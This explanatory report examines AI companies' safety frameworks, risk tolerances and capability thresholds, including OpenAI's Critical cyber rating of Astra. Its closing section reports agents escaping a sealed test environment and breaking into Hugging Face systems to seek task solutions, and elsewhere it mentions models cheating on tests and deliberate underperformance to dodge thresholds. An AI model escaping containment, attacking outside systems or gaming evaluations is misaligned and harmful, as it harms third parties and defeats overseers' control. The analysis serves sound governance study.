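Companies did worst at risk analysis and evaluation, the area that contains the thresholds. Meta scored highest of the twelve on defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No company stated what probability it would accept for a harm of a given size. Eight scored 10% or less on numerical capability triggers, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" used instead of a numerical level. None scored above 10% on numerical pass marks for safeguards against misuse, and none fully justified how it paired triggers with safeguards. Google DeepMind scored highest on justifying that pairing, with 50%, partly because it linked security levels to particular dangers.

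The results for testing were more mixed. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how it draws out a model's full ability, while five companies scored zero. Anthropic scored 100% for stating how often it would repeat its tests, measured in both time and computing power. METR had counted conditions for halting development in eight of these companies' frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues also graded how firm and complete each promise was, and gave none more than 50%. Every company scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

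A company that copied the best commitment any rival had made on each criterion would score 54%. That is three times the median, which weakens the defence that stronger commitments are impractical. The defence is more convincing when a company lacks a precise risk estimate than when it lacks an internal auditor. Combining the best commitments on governance gives 75%, and companies could borrow most of them from banks and airlines. The same exercise gives only 39% on risk analysis, where Stelling and colleagues allow that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

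Some of the best commitments also come from companies with less at stake. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored highest. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that does not build leading models may find it easier to promise a great deal. SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning, so readers can check the scores.

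The study grades written commitments rather than conduct, so a company with strong private practices scores badly if its framework is short, and a company can score well while breaking its promises. For example, xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers report them. The scores also don't reflect Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, because the researchers graded version 2.2.

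A more important limit is that the researchers marked whether a company had described a threshold, not whether the threshold was in the right place. They acknowledge that a company could earn a good score with clearly defined triggers that are set too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore does not show whether its thresholds are lax or strict, and a perfect score would not have shown this either. The low scores do show that outsiders usually lack the information they would need to tell.

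### The AI Safety Index

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader but less detailed. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators, only four of which concern safety frameworks. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

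Reviewers gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework but still got a D−, only one step below xAI, partly because the reviewers credited them for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral, which also had no published framework, failed. The reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the company had no defined decision-maker and no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

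The grades look more favorable than SaferAI's percentages, but the complaints are similar. The reviewers found that thresholds are rarely quantitative and give the public little chance to examine what evidence would lead to stronger safeguards. They objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. They also found that no company had run uplift trials with human participants on the flagship models the index covers. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so outsiders could not have caught a dangerous model before OpenAI's own staff were using it widely.

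This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence. Its own panel did only the grading. The two assessments still rank some companies differently. SaferAI put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while the institute's reviewers put Meta a step below, though they were also looking at newer frameworks.

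Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share those concerns. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add the safety controls that suit them. That is a fair point about ordinary business use, but it does not address customers who want the controls removed.

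Both assessments judge frameworks mainly from documents. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker instead runs the same 17 sets of tests on models from different developers. iAfrica reports that the rate at which models cheated to get a good score ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Although Gray Swan also develops tests with Nvidia, it found an Nvidia model the most vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in material it was processing. The tracker cannot show whether a company applied its own thresholds honestly, but it gives outsiders results that no developer selected, which meets most of the seventh requirement.

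### Do precise thresholds backfire?

A company could object that precision is a mistake in so young a field, because it invites gaming and because precise thresholds age badly.

A company that knows the trigger is 10 networks out of 40 can game the test by training its model to do badly on those networks, or by no longer trying to draw out the model's ability once the model has taken over nine. If this raised the share of dangerous models that pass from 5% to 50%, then with a prior of 10%, a model that passed would have a 5.5% chance of being dangerous instead of 0.6%. That is still better than the 8.6% chance left by the weak test in the earlier example. The company can reduce the problem by publishing the rule but letting the laboratory keep the replicas secret and replace them regularly.

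Keeping a threshold from going out of date is harder. Replicas of today's hospital networks may be a poor guide to the defences hospitals will have in 2029. Google DeepMind once described its trigger for automated AI research as a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, of the rate of progress in 2020–2024. Stelling and colleagues note that the next version of its framework drops the doubling and refers only to "historical rates". The newer wording will not go out of date, but it makes it much harder to tell when a model has reached the threshold.

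Stelling and colleagues distinguish two uses of a framework. If a company writes one mainly to improve its own practice, flexible wording may be appropriate while everyone is still learning. If regulators and the public are supposed to hold the company to it, they need commitments they can check. The researchers don't say which use is right, but they find that current frameworks suit the first better.

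The usual reply to the objection is that nobody can break a vague threshold. In California, large developers face penalties for violating their own frameworks. A company that promised to block 99% of dangerous requests and blocked 97% would clearly have violated its framework, but it would have a good defence if it had promised only "appropriate safeguards". The law therefore gives an honest company a reason to be less specific than it could be, at least while its rivals remain free to be vague.

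The reply does not prove that precise thresholds are good. xAI's pass mark of about one half on a test of honesty was precise, and a model could fail it, but it was low and perhaps irrelevant to catastrophe. A precise threshold on a poor test may do harm if people take a pass as proof of safety. The better answer to the objection is to keep some precise commitments for longer than others. The harm, the response and the people who decide can stay fixed for years, while the test and the number will need revision. The company can publish each revision, with a date and a reason, before it tests the next model.

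Gaming a precise threshold also leaves evidence. Outsiders might notice that one model after another takes over exactly nine networks, or that a model does far worse on the official replicas than on similar ones they built themselves. A company with a vague threshold leaves no such evidence because it has no need to game the threshold.

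## How much risk is acceptable

A company can word a trigger clearly, test for it well and still set it at the wrong level. The right level depends on the company's risk tolerance, which none of the twelve companies SaferAI graded had stated as a probability.

### What a tolerance has to state

Calling a risk "low enough" is meaningless without a probability, a severity and a period. The fictional company described at the start of this report accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a thousand people. If it accepted that chance each day instead, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be about 3.6%. If the attack killed a million people, expected deaths would be a thousand times higher. California's law sets a minimum severity of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but doesn't specify an acceptable probability.

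A tolerance also needs a scope, such as a single model, a company or the whole industry. Suppose ten companies each release five models a year, and each model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Every company could truthfully report that its models were within tolerance, while the industry as a whole ran a risk of about 1 in 200 a year.

It also matters who bears the risk and who gains. An airline passenger chooses to fly and benefits from the trip. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a terrorist planned with a chatbot's help may never have used the chatbot, while the developer's investors, staff and customers will have benefited from it. Bystanders may gain too if the same model speeds up vaccine research. But a company that adds up everyone's gains and losses could accept a risk that the people exposed to it would refuse. No company has published the level of risk it accepts,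 so those people cannot object to it.

### Nuclear plants, aircraft and the British limits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ties its safety goals to the dangers people already face. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. If other accidents killed 5 people in 10,000 each year, the limit for reactor accidents would be 1 in 2 million a year.

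These goals were policy rather than regulation, though they influenced the NRC's regulatory decisions. In 1990 the commission told its staff to use them to define "how safe is safe enough". They are annual averages, and the NRC (1998) considered adding a separate goal for temporary periods of much higher risk, such as when operators have partly drained a reactor's coolant system. An AI company's risk could also rise temporarily, in the week between someone publishing a jailbreak and the company blocking it. If the risk that week were fifty times its usual level, the annual average would less than double.

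Aircraft designers work to a much smaller number, and European advisory material, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, explains where it came from. About 10% of serious accidents were due to problems with aircraft systems, and regulators thought that new designs should do no worse. This gave them a limit of one serious accident from such problems in 10 million flight hours. Checking a design against that limit would require analysing all its systems together, so the guidance assumes, "arbitrarily" by its own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that dividing the limit equally among them allows each failure to happen once in a billion flight hours.

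A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so a manufacturer cannot show that a design meets the standard just by flying it. Instead, engineers combine the failure rates of parts they can test. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of the faults that stop one pump also stop the other, the aircraft will lose both about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times as often as the standard allows. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration rule, standardised the criteria for this kind of analysis across systems including flight controls and engines.

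The United Kingdom uses two limits on risk, an approach associated with its workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. The country's nuclear regulator sets them at a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in a million chance of death a year, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). A risk above the higher limit is unacceptable, and one below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Engineers call this "as low as reasonably practicable".

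These British figures would not be enough for an AI company, because they limit only the risk to each individual. If an AI model were certain to kill 1,000 random people every year, each of the world's 8 billion people would face an annual risk of only 1 in 8 million. That is well inside the "broadly acceptable" range, yet no government would accept those deaths. A tolerance for AI catastrophes has to limit the chance of a large event as well as the risk to each individual.

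### The data behind the numbers

Aviation regulators had accident records, and engineers could measure how often parts failed. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, cites this data and aviation's well-understood failure modes. AI has no comparable history of catastrophes. It may fail in ways nobody has seen before, and the effects depend on how people and institutions respond. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, warns against relying on the analogy with nuclear power and aviation, and reports that participants at the AI Action Summit thought similar limits would be difficult to set for AI.

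AI companies can measure how often a filter stops a dangerous request, and can repeat the test thousands of times. They mostly lack data about the world outside the model, such as how many people are seriously trying to cause a catastrophe, how often they would fail without AI, and how many would give up after a refusal. Attackers also look for the weakest safeguard, so safeguards don't fail at random the way pumps do. A jailbreak that defeats a model's training may defeat its filter too, so a company cannot multiply the two failure rates as if they were independent.

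The older industries' risk estimates are also less solid than they look. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the NRC's approach, pointed to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two nuclear plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. In the first calculations, an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, but in later ones it was only twice as likely. The group also found that a backup shutdown system had proved much less reliable in practice than estimated.

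The lack of good data is a reason to distrust precise estimates of AI risk, but it doesn't justify failing to state a tolerance, because people can decide how much risk to accept before they know how large the risk is. Aviation regulators had to guess the number of failures, and engineers could argue about the guess because the regulators published it.

### From a tolerance to a trigger

Suppose that criminals make two serious attempts a year at a catastrophic attack, and that 1% of attempts succeed without AI. A company decides that its model may add no more than 0.001 successes a year, or one every thousand years. With two attempts a year, the model may raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points, from 1% to 1.05%.

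In general, if *q* is the success rate without AI, *T* the tolerated number of extra successes a year and *n* the number of attempts a year, then:

highest acceptable success rate = *q* + *T* / *n*

With twenty attempts a year, the limit falls to 1.005%. The table shows that the limit depends heavily on the number of attempts, which is the figure the company is least likely to know.

| Serious attempts a year | Highest acceptable success rate | Extra successes a year if AI doubles the rate to 2% | Compared with the tolerance |
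|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (one in fifty years) | 6% | 0.0002 | One fifth |
| 0.2 (one in five years) | 1.5% | 0.002 | Twice |
| 2 | 1.05% | 0.02 | 20 times |
| 20 | 1.005% | 0.2 | 200 times |

A trigger set at a doubling of the success rate would therefore be far too lax if there were two attempts a year and stricter than necessary if there were one every fifty years, even with the same model, test and risk tolerance.

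The company would need to base its limit on the average of its estimates, not the middle one. Suppose it thinks that 0.2, 2 and 20 attempts a year are equally likely. The average is 7.4, and most of that comes from the highest estimate, even if the company doubts it. The limit that keeps the expected number of extra successes within the tolerance is then about 1.014%. If the company used the middle figure of two attempts, it would accept almost four times as much extra risk as it meant to.

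The formula also assumes that the model does not change how many people try. If the model led to one more attempt a year without making any attempt more likely to succeed, it would add 0.01 successes a year, ten times the tolerance. An uplift trial would not measure this effect, because the testers decide how many people take part.

Even a company that knew the number of attempts would struggle to test for such a small change. Suppose that 10% of novices can produce a workable plan without AI and that 10% of those plans succeed, which gives the original 1%. If the model helps only with planning, it reaches the 1.05% limit when 10.5% of novices can produce a workable plan. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards, testers would need about 58,000 novices in each group, compared with 100 in the fictional trial at the beginning.

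The calculation is still useful because it shows what a company should do when its trial is too small. If there are two attempts a year, no affordable trial could show that the model's help is within the tolerance. The company should then add safeguards unless it has other good evidence that the model does not help. Anthropic did much the same when it added its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. If there is one attempt in fifty years, the model could raise the share of novices with a workable plan from 10% to 60% before reaching the limit, and a trial with a hundred people in each group could easily detect an increase that large.

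### Whether to rely on the estimate or the ability

Koessler and her co-authors would use risk estimates to help set capability triggers, but would not let the estimates determine most release decisions. They describe a "risk threshold", their term for a risk tolerance, that would limit how much an AI system may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Such a limit is more principled than a capability trigger because it concerns the harm itself, but it is harder to evaluate reliably.

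Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first define its risk tolerance, then use it to help set its capability triggers, and then rely mainly on those triggers for decisions. If risk estimates become more reliable, companies should use them more directly. The researchers also think regulators should explore such limits, because regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set them.

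The Frontier Model Forum also favours capability triggers for now, as a compromise between limits on the computing power used in training and limits on risk. Computing power is easy to measure, but a limit on it can miss a small, efficient model that is dangerous. A limit on risk has the most direct link to harm, but developers cannot yet estimate risk well. A model's capabilities are a better indicator of danger than computing power and are easier to measure than risk. The Forum concedes that capability triggers may not account for how people will use a model after its release.

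Risk is hard to measure, but a company that chooses a capability trigger is also choosing how much risk to tolerate. If it sets the trigger at a doubling, and expects two attempts a year with a 1% success rate, it has accepted almost 0.02 extra successes a year from a model just below the trigger. Leaving that figure out of the framework only makes it harder for others to object. The Forum represents companies that would rather not announce how many deaths they are prepared to risk, which is a reason to be wary of its advice on this point. However, Koessler and her co-authors reach much the same practical conclusion.

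Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about these choices in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. They invited 379 people, some from the OECD's network of AI experts and others who were AI researchers outside it, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation had 45 participants.

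| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a tolerance | 1.44 |
| A lack of reliable risk estimates makes tolerances hard to set and apply | 1.23 |
| Risk tolerances should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative | 0.62 |
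| Risk tolerances should help to set capability triggers | 0.56 |
| A company must not release a model that exceeds a risk tolerance | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts supported using a tolerance in release decisions more than using one to set triggers, the role that Koessler and colleagues emphasise. Schuett and colleagues note, however, that some respondents may have misunderstood the statement about setting triggers. The experts were evenly balanced on whether a company should automatically withhold a model that exceeds a tolerance, mainly because they distrusted the estimates. They preferred that the company examine such a model further before releasing it (1.49).

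The experts gave almost equal support to three ways of choosing the figure: expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They gave no net support (−0.02) to inferring a tolerance from the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving. They also tended to agree that AI's particular problems make other industries' limits hard to apply (0.82). That is compatible with their support for using those limits if the limits are a starting point for argument rather than figures to copy.

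Respondents also supported the British arrangement. They agreed that risk should be unacceptable above one level (1.25) and broadly acceptable below a lower one (0.91), with a duty in between to reduce it unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate (0.90).

Respondents from private companies gave less support to the statement that capability triggers should be based on risk tolerances, rating it −0.08, compared with 0.70 among everyone else. This is consistent with the suspicion that companies prefer thresholds that don't specify how much risk is acceptable. But only about a fifth of the respondents who gave their sector worked in the private sector, and the survey had no question about their motives.

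Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. They did not ask respondents whether thresholds were a good idea, and only 116 people completed the survey. Schuett and one of his advisers on the questionnaire had also co-written the paper on risk thresholds. The survey is good evidence that experts distrust thresholds set by companies alone, but it cannot establish how much risk is acceptable.

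### Choosing a baseline

The worked example measured extra risk against a world without AI, but a company could get a different result from the same test by choosing another baseline. Suppose models already on sale have raised the attackers' success rate from 1% to 1.04%, and a new model would raise it to 1.08%. With two attempts a year, the new model would add 0.0008 successes a year compared with today, which is within the tolerance of 0.001. Compared with a world without AI, the increase would be 0.0016 successes a year, which exceeds the tolerance.

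A company can use today's world as the baseline to see what its next release will change, while the public can use a world without AI to see how much danger AI has added overall. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists other possible baselines, including human performance, the models available in a fixed year such as 2023, and the company's own previous model. If a company always uses its previous model, the baseline rises with every release, and the total danger can grow without limit. That choice is still tempting because each new version may be only slightly more dangerous than the last.

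Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because the difference in risk between two models is easier to measure than the total risk. European transport regulators also use a comparison. Their principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, which stops standards from falling. Some AI companies, however, have adopted clauses that use a comparison to allow weaker safeguards.

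### When a rival releases first

By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred in some way to marginal risk compared with competitors' models, according to Williams and colleagues: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Their wording differed considerably. Microsoft said it would consider how much help a model gives beyond existing tools, including open-weight models. Google DeepMind said it might adjust its security levels if other public models had similar abilities and weaker security.

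Meta went further by building the comparison into its trigger. A model reached Meta's critical level only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Under a literal reading, two equally dangerous models from different companies could both fall short of that level, because an attacker who lost access to one could use the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

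Anthropic broadened its clause. The first version of its policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could consider lowering its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's triggers without equivalent protection.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced a clause that applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own requirements, but it must first:

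- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The framework itself, as Williams and colleagues quote it, also requires OpenAI to share information that supports its claim to be more protective.

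There is a reasonable case for such a clause, because a strict filter on OpenAI's model may inconvenience biologists without stopping terrorists, who can use a rival's model instead. The case is strongest when the rival's model is open-weight, since nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied.

This argument, however, assumes that attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues doubt all three assumptions. An attacker may know only the most famous chatbot, or lack the skill to run an open-weight model. Two models may also be more useful together if each is good at a different part of the task.

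The argument works badly for accidents. If a chatbot gives harmful medical advice to a small share of its users, a second chatbot with the same flaw will harm additional people. Similarly, if two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

Blaming another company is also a weak defence when a harm has several causes. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of someone who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused their disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own conduct made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

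If every company adopted OpenAI's last condition and could measure safeguards perfectly, standards would not fall indefinitely. A careful company could lower its safeguards until they were only slightly better than a careless company's, but the careless company could not cite the careful one to justify lowering its own. One careless company would still determine how far all the others could lower theirs.

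Companies can't measure each other's safeguards perfectly, though, because they keep some protections secret and struggle to judge even their own models' abilities. Two companies could each underestimate the other's safeguards and relax their own, each honestly believing it was still the more careful. Williams and colleagues worry about a "race to the bottom", in which one company's decision leads others to cut their safeguards quickly, and about a slower decline in which nobody notices how much safeguards have weakened overall because every step is small.

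Suppose companies relax their standards six times, each time raising the accepted risk by 10% from its previous level. The accepted risk rises by about 77% in total, because 1.1 to the sixth power is about 1.77. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year becomes about 1 in 5,600, although nobody proposed raising it by more than 10% at a time.

A fixed baseline would prevent this. If companies had to measure every relaxation against the original tolerance and could exceed that tolerance by no more than 10% in total, the first relaxation would use up the allowance and the second would break the rule. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge each adjustment publicly would help outsiders track the total increase only if it also published the risk it had accepted before and after each adjustment.

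## Dangerous-capability levels and the tests behind them

Nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe from a test result, so companies mostly define their triggers by what a model can do. The wording determines how much dangerous help a model can give before its developer has to respond. But even a sensibly worded trigger will miss a dangerous model if the tests behind it are weak.

### What the triggers cover

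The table compares triggers at three companies. OpenAI's entries come from the framework it adopted in April 2025. The biology entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which lists its members' levels as of May 2025. Anthropic's biology entry therefore predates its July 2026 policy, which separates non-novel weapons from novel ones. Anthropic's entry for automated research uses the wording from early 2026.

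| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | High: gives novices meaningful extra help in making a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes production without people | Lower level: significantly helps people with a basic scientific background. Upper level: substantially helps moderately resourced state programmes | Significantly helps an actor with few resources, and so substantially increases their ability to cause mass casualties |
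| Cyberattack | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | No trigger of its own | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | High: equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer. Critical: works as a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Speeds up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |

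**Biological weapons.** Each of the six frameworks the Forum compares uses a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" to describe how much help a model must give to reach the threshold. The Forum concedes that developers must therefore use their own judgment, which makes companies' results hard to compare. Zach Stein-Perlman points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or 100% of them. If two novices a year made a serious attempt, the model would add one success every 5,000 years in the first case and two every year in the second.

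OpenAI's baseline is stricter because it measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. A model can't stay below the threshold just because it is only slightly more useful than last year's chatbot. Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, while Amazon uses whatever is publicly available now.

OpenAI's two levels also leave a gap between them. High concerns novices and known threats, while Critical mostly concerns experts and new threats. A model that helped a trained biologist make a known pathogen, but was too technical to be much use to a novice, would reach neither level. Microsoft's framework covers this case at its "medium" level. The case is realistic, because the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and still failed in its attempts to make biological weapons in the early 1990s.

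Meta's 2025 framework set the most demanding test, since a model reached the top level only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. One of Meta's biological scenarios also required small groups of low or moderate skill to carry out complex laboratory work "consistently". But attackers don't need consistency, because even if a model gave such a group only a one in five chance of success per attempt, the group would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The strict wording applied only to Meta's threshold for stopping development. Meta would hold a model back at a lower level, if it gave significant help without enabling the whole scenario.

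**Cyberattack.** Both examples in OpenAI's High level involve "automating" attacks or the discovery of flaws. Stein-Perlman worries that a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work. A criminal group whose members still directed every attack would do a lot more damage if a model let them attack thirty companies a month instead of ten. OpenAI could count that as removing a bottleneck, but the wording doesn't require it to.

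OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* made the lower level, High, somewhat clearer. A model would be High if, for instance, it could develop a working *zero-day* exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. After scores on hacking challenges rose from 27% to 76% between models released in August and November 2025, OpenAI began planning as though every new model could be High, which made the exact position of that level less important. Stein-Perlman also thought the Critical level sounded extremely high.

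Google DeepMind's wording leaves no such gap in principle, because any model that adds severe harm has reached the trigger. But no test measures added harm directly, so an outsider would struggle to show that the company had misjudged a model. None of Anthropic's four capability thresholds covers cyberattacks, yet the company still delayed its Mythos-class models for the sake of cyber safeguards, so a company can be cautious about a risk even without a threshold for it.

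**Automated AI research.** Stein-Perlman does not think OpenAI's High level is lax here, because models below it don't frighten him in this category. The range between High and Critical is more worrying. OpenAI's example of Critical acceleration is making an advance like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks, five times faster than in 2024. A model that quadrupled the speed of research would deliver such an advance every five weeks without meeting that condition, whereas Anthropic's wording would have covered a doubling. OpenAI also requires the acceleration to last several months, so it could go through three generations of models before meeting the condition. A superhuman research agent would count as Critical sooner. Until a model reaches Critical, the only safeguard the framework lists specifically for this danger is better security.

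### How OpenAI rated Astra

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded, from a few days of internal test results and the opinions of experts, that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached Critical for cyberattacks. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and said it would have government agencies and outside organisations test the model. In Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release.

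On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. Staff were expected to pause any activity that triggered an alert from the new monitoring system unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

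It isn't clear how much of this was due to the threshold. OpenAI's models had attacked another company in July, and *Path to Astra*, which announced the final rating, describes the two-week pause as a response to that attack. The August announcement cites both the attack and Astra. The possible Critical rating clearly did lead to two changes. OpenAI extended monitoring from training and tests to all use of Astra with tools, and applied its strictest security requirements to all work with Astra. On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still paused until they met those requirements.

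OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September. The evidence it published included:

- a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws;
- much better results than GPT-5.6 Sol on a new test with 20 serious flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript in web browsers;
- two previously unknown flaws that Astra found and used during that second test;
- an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file;
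- another attack that turned an ordinary user account on a well-defended operating system into one with full control.

OpenAI built the second test because it worried that Astra might have seen the ExploitBench flaws in training, so the result is more convincing than a perfect score on the public test alone. But the Critical definition requires a model to exploit flaws in "many" well-defended critical systems or to devise and carry out new attack strategies. The examples in the announcement cover a browser, a JavaScript engine and an operating system. An outsider cannot confirm from them that the model met the definition, though if OpenAI got the rating wrong on this evidence, it erred on the side of caution.

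The rating caused little further delay. OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before announcing the rating, and the same announcement declared the safeguards sufficient for release. This may have been good practice, since OpenAI acted on "cannot rule out" instead of waiting for proof, or OpenAI may have declared the threshold crossed only once doing so would cause little disruption to its work. The evidence doesn't settle which reading is right, partly because OpenAI published no pass mark for safeguards at the Critical level. It wrote that they must "robustly prevent" malicious use but didn't specify what share of attacks they had to stop.

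OpenAI began the release on 3 September with its *Safety overview* (2026), which described new monitoring of Astra's actions outside the company. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, with a programme for defenders to follow. OpenAI had warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The Critical rating therefore limited what customers could do with Astra and led OpenAI to monitor it more closely, but it did not delay the release for long.

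### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack is a harder test of OpenAI's levels, because OpenAI had not rated the models responsible as Critical. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters it uses in its products and relied on a sealed-off environment to contain the models.

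From 8 July the agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, and found login credentials that some of its users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service, gained full control of at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face incident the next day.

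Two models took part. OpenAI had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, High. The other did most of the damage. OpenAI describes it as an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and says it never intended to release the model (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI cannot have rated that model Critical before the attack, because it later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical. Real harm therefore came from models that OpenAI had not placed at its top level.

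This could mean the Critical level is lax or that OpenAI had underrated the research model. A model is Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets. The agents' goal was even less specific, since nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and they found and combined flaws nobody had told them about. If Hugging Face counts as well defended, the research model arguably met the definition and the testing was at fault. If it doesn't, partly because the exposed credentials gave the agents a way in, then a model can break into a real company without reaching Critical.

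The harm was also far below the framework's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. The attack therefore shows that models rated below Critical can cause real harm, but it doesn't show that they can cause a catastrophe.

A defender of the framework could add that the High level already requires safeguards. OpenAI believes the safeguards in its products would have prevented the attack, but it was not using them during the test. The framework requires protection against a High model's own misbehaviour for "large-scale internal deployment", and a capability test may not count as deployment. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that release to customers is no longer the important barrier,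 because a capable model that pursues the wrong goals could cause harm during training or internal tests.

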